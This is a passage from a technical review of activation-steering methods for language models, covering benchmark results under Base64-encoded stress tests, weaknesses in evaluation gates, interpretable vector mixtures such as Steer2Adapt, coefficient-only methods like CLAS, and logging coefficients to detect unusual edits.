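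| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, Base64 | Lowest share kept under stress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 66% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 76% |
| Gemma-7B | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 83% |

Ding and colleagues conclude that steering is brittle, but most of the failures at the third gate come from Base64. Without it, seven of the eight combinations would have passed. The questions have two options, so a model that could not read the encoded question would score near 0.5. Unsteered scores under stress would show whether the steering failed or the model could not read the question, but the benchmark does not report them.

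The third gate is also easier for weak vectors to pass. A vector that starts below 0.625 can fall to chance and still keep 80 per cent of its score, so Gemma's pass means little. The first gate would exclude such a vector, so the gates are more informative together than separately.

Some results for the hallucination dataset may contain a copying error. The Llama-2-7B scores on ordinary prompts are identical to those for the corrigibility dataset in every row. A vector computed from a tenth of the data also appears to raise one score from 0.36 to 0.70.

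Consistent changes in a model's activations do not guarantee a consistent effect on its behaviour, which supports the earlier warning about variance. When a probe direction was used to steer Llama-2-13B on encoded questions, the shifts it caused in the activations became more alike, with their average cosine to the mean shift rising from 0.60 to 0.91, but the steering still failed to produce the intended behaviour.

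These tests cover only fixed vectors. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) describes a later evaluation suite that includes HyperSteer and FLAS, with prompting and fine-tuning for comparison. An engineer auditing a learned function can also repeat steps 1 and 3 under each stress, provided every condition has an unsteered run.

### Designs that make auditing easier

A function that only mixes a short list of named vectors leaves less to audit, because an engineer can read its few weights. Steer2Adapt's weights for a coding task increased conscientiousness and reduced openness, which Han and colleagues interpret as a preference for structure over exploration. Its weights for reducing social bias are harder to interpret, because the search relied most on honesty and reduced fairness.

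Despite this restriction, Steer2Adapt's mixture scored higher in 23 of 27 combinations of task and model than ordinary steering with a difference of means computed from the same few examples. The mixtures lowered accuracy on English grammar tests by an average of 2.37 per cent. The list has to suit the task, because mixtures of safety vectors made reasoning substantially worse. Han and colleagues did not compare their mixtures with a freely generated vector, so the full effect of a short list on performance is unknown. A version that changed the weights for every prompt would need steps 1 to 3 again.

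Another option is to keep one direction and learn only its coefficient. This restriction helped CLAS when training examples were scarce, but with 100 examples CLAS scored about 5 points lower than ReFT, so the restriction seems to hurt performance more as the amount of data grows.

If an edit's strength is limited, it will rarely make the model choose a word it had almost ruled out, although small changes can add up over a long answer. Shafran and Geva found that, while text remained mostly fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the probability that an edit added went to the 2.5 per cent of tokens that were already most likely. Random directions showed the same pattern. DSAS limits edit strength and CLAS does not, but they also train the coefficient differently, so CLAS's higher scores do not show how much the limit lowers performance.

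Logging has no effect on steering quality. For CLAS in Qwen2.5-7B, a complete record takes 28 coefficients per token, one for each layer, whereas recording the full edit at every layer would take about 100,000 numbers. An engineer can use the record to compare live use with the audit and raise an alarm when a coefficient leaves the range seen in testing. The system could then fall back on the average edit, and step 1 has already measured what is lost by doing so. This alarm catches rare inputs that produce an unusual edit, but it misses those where the model responds unusually to an ordinary edit.
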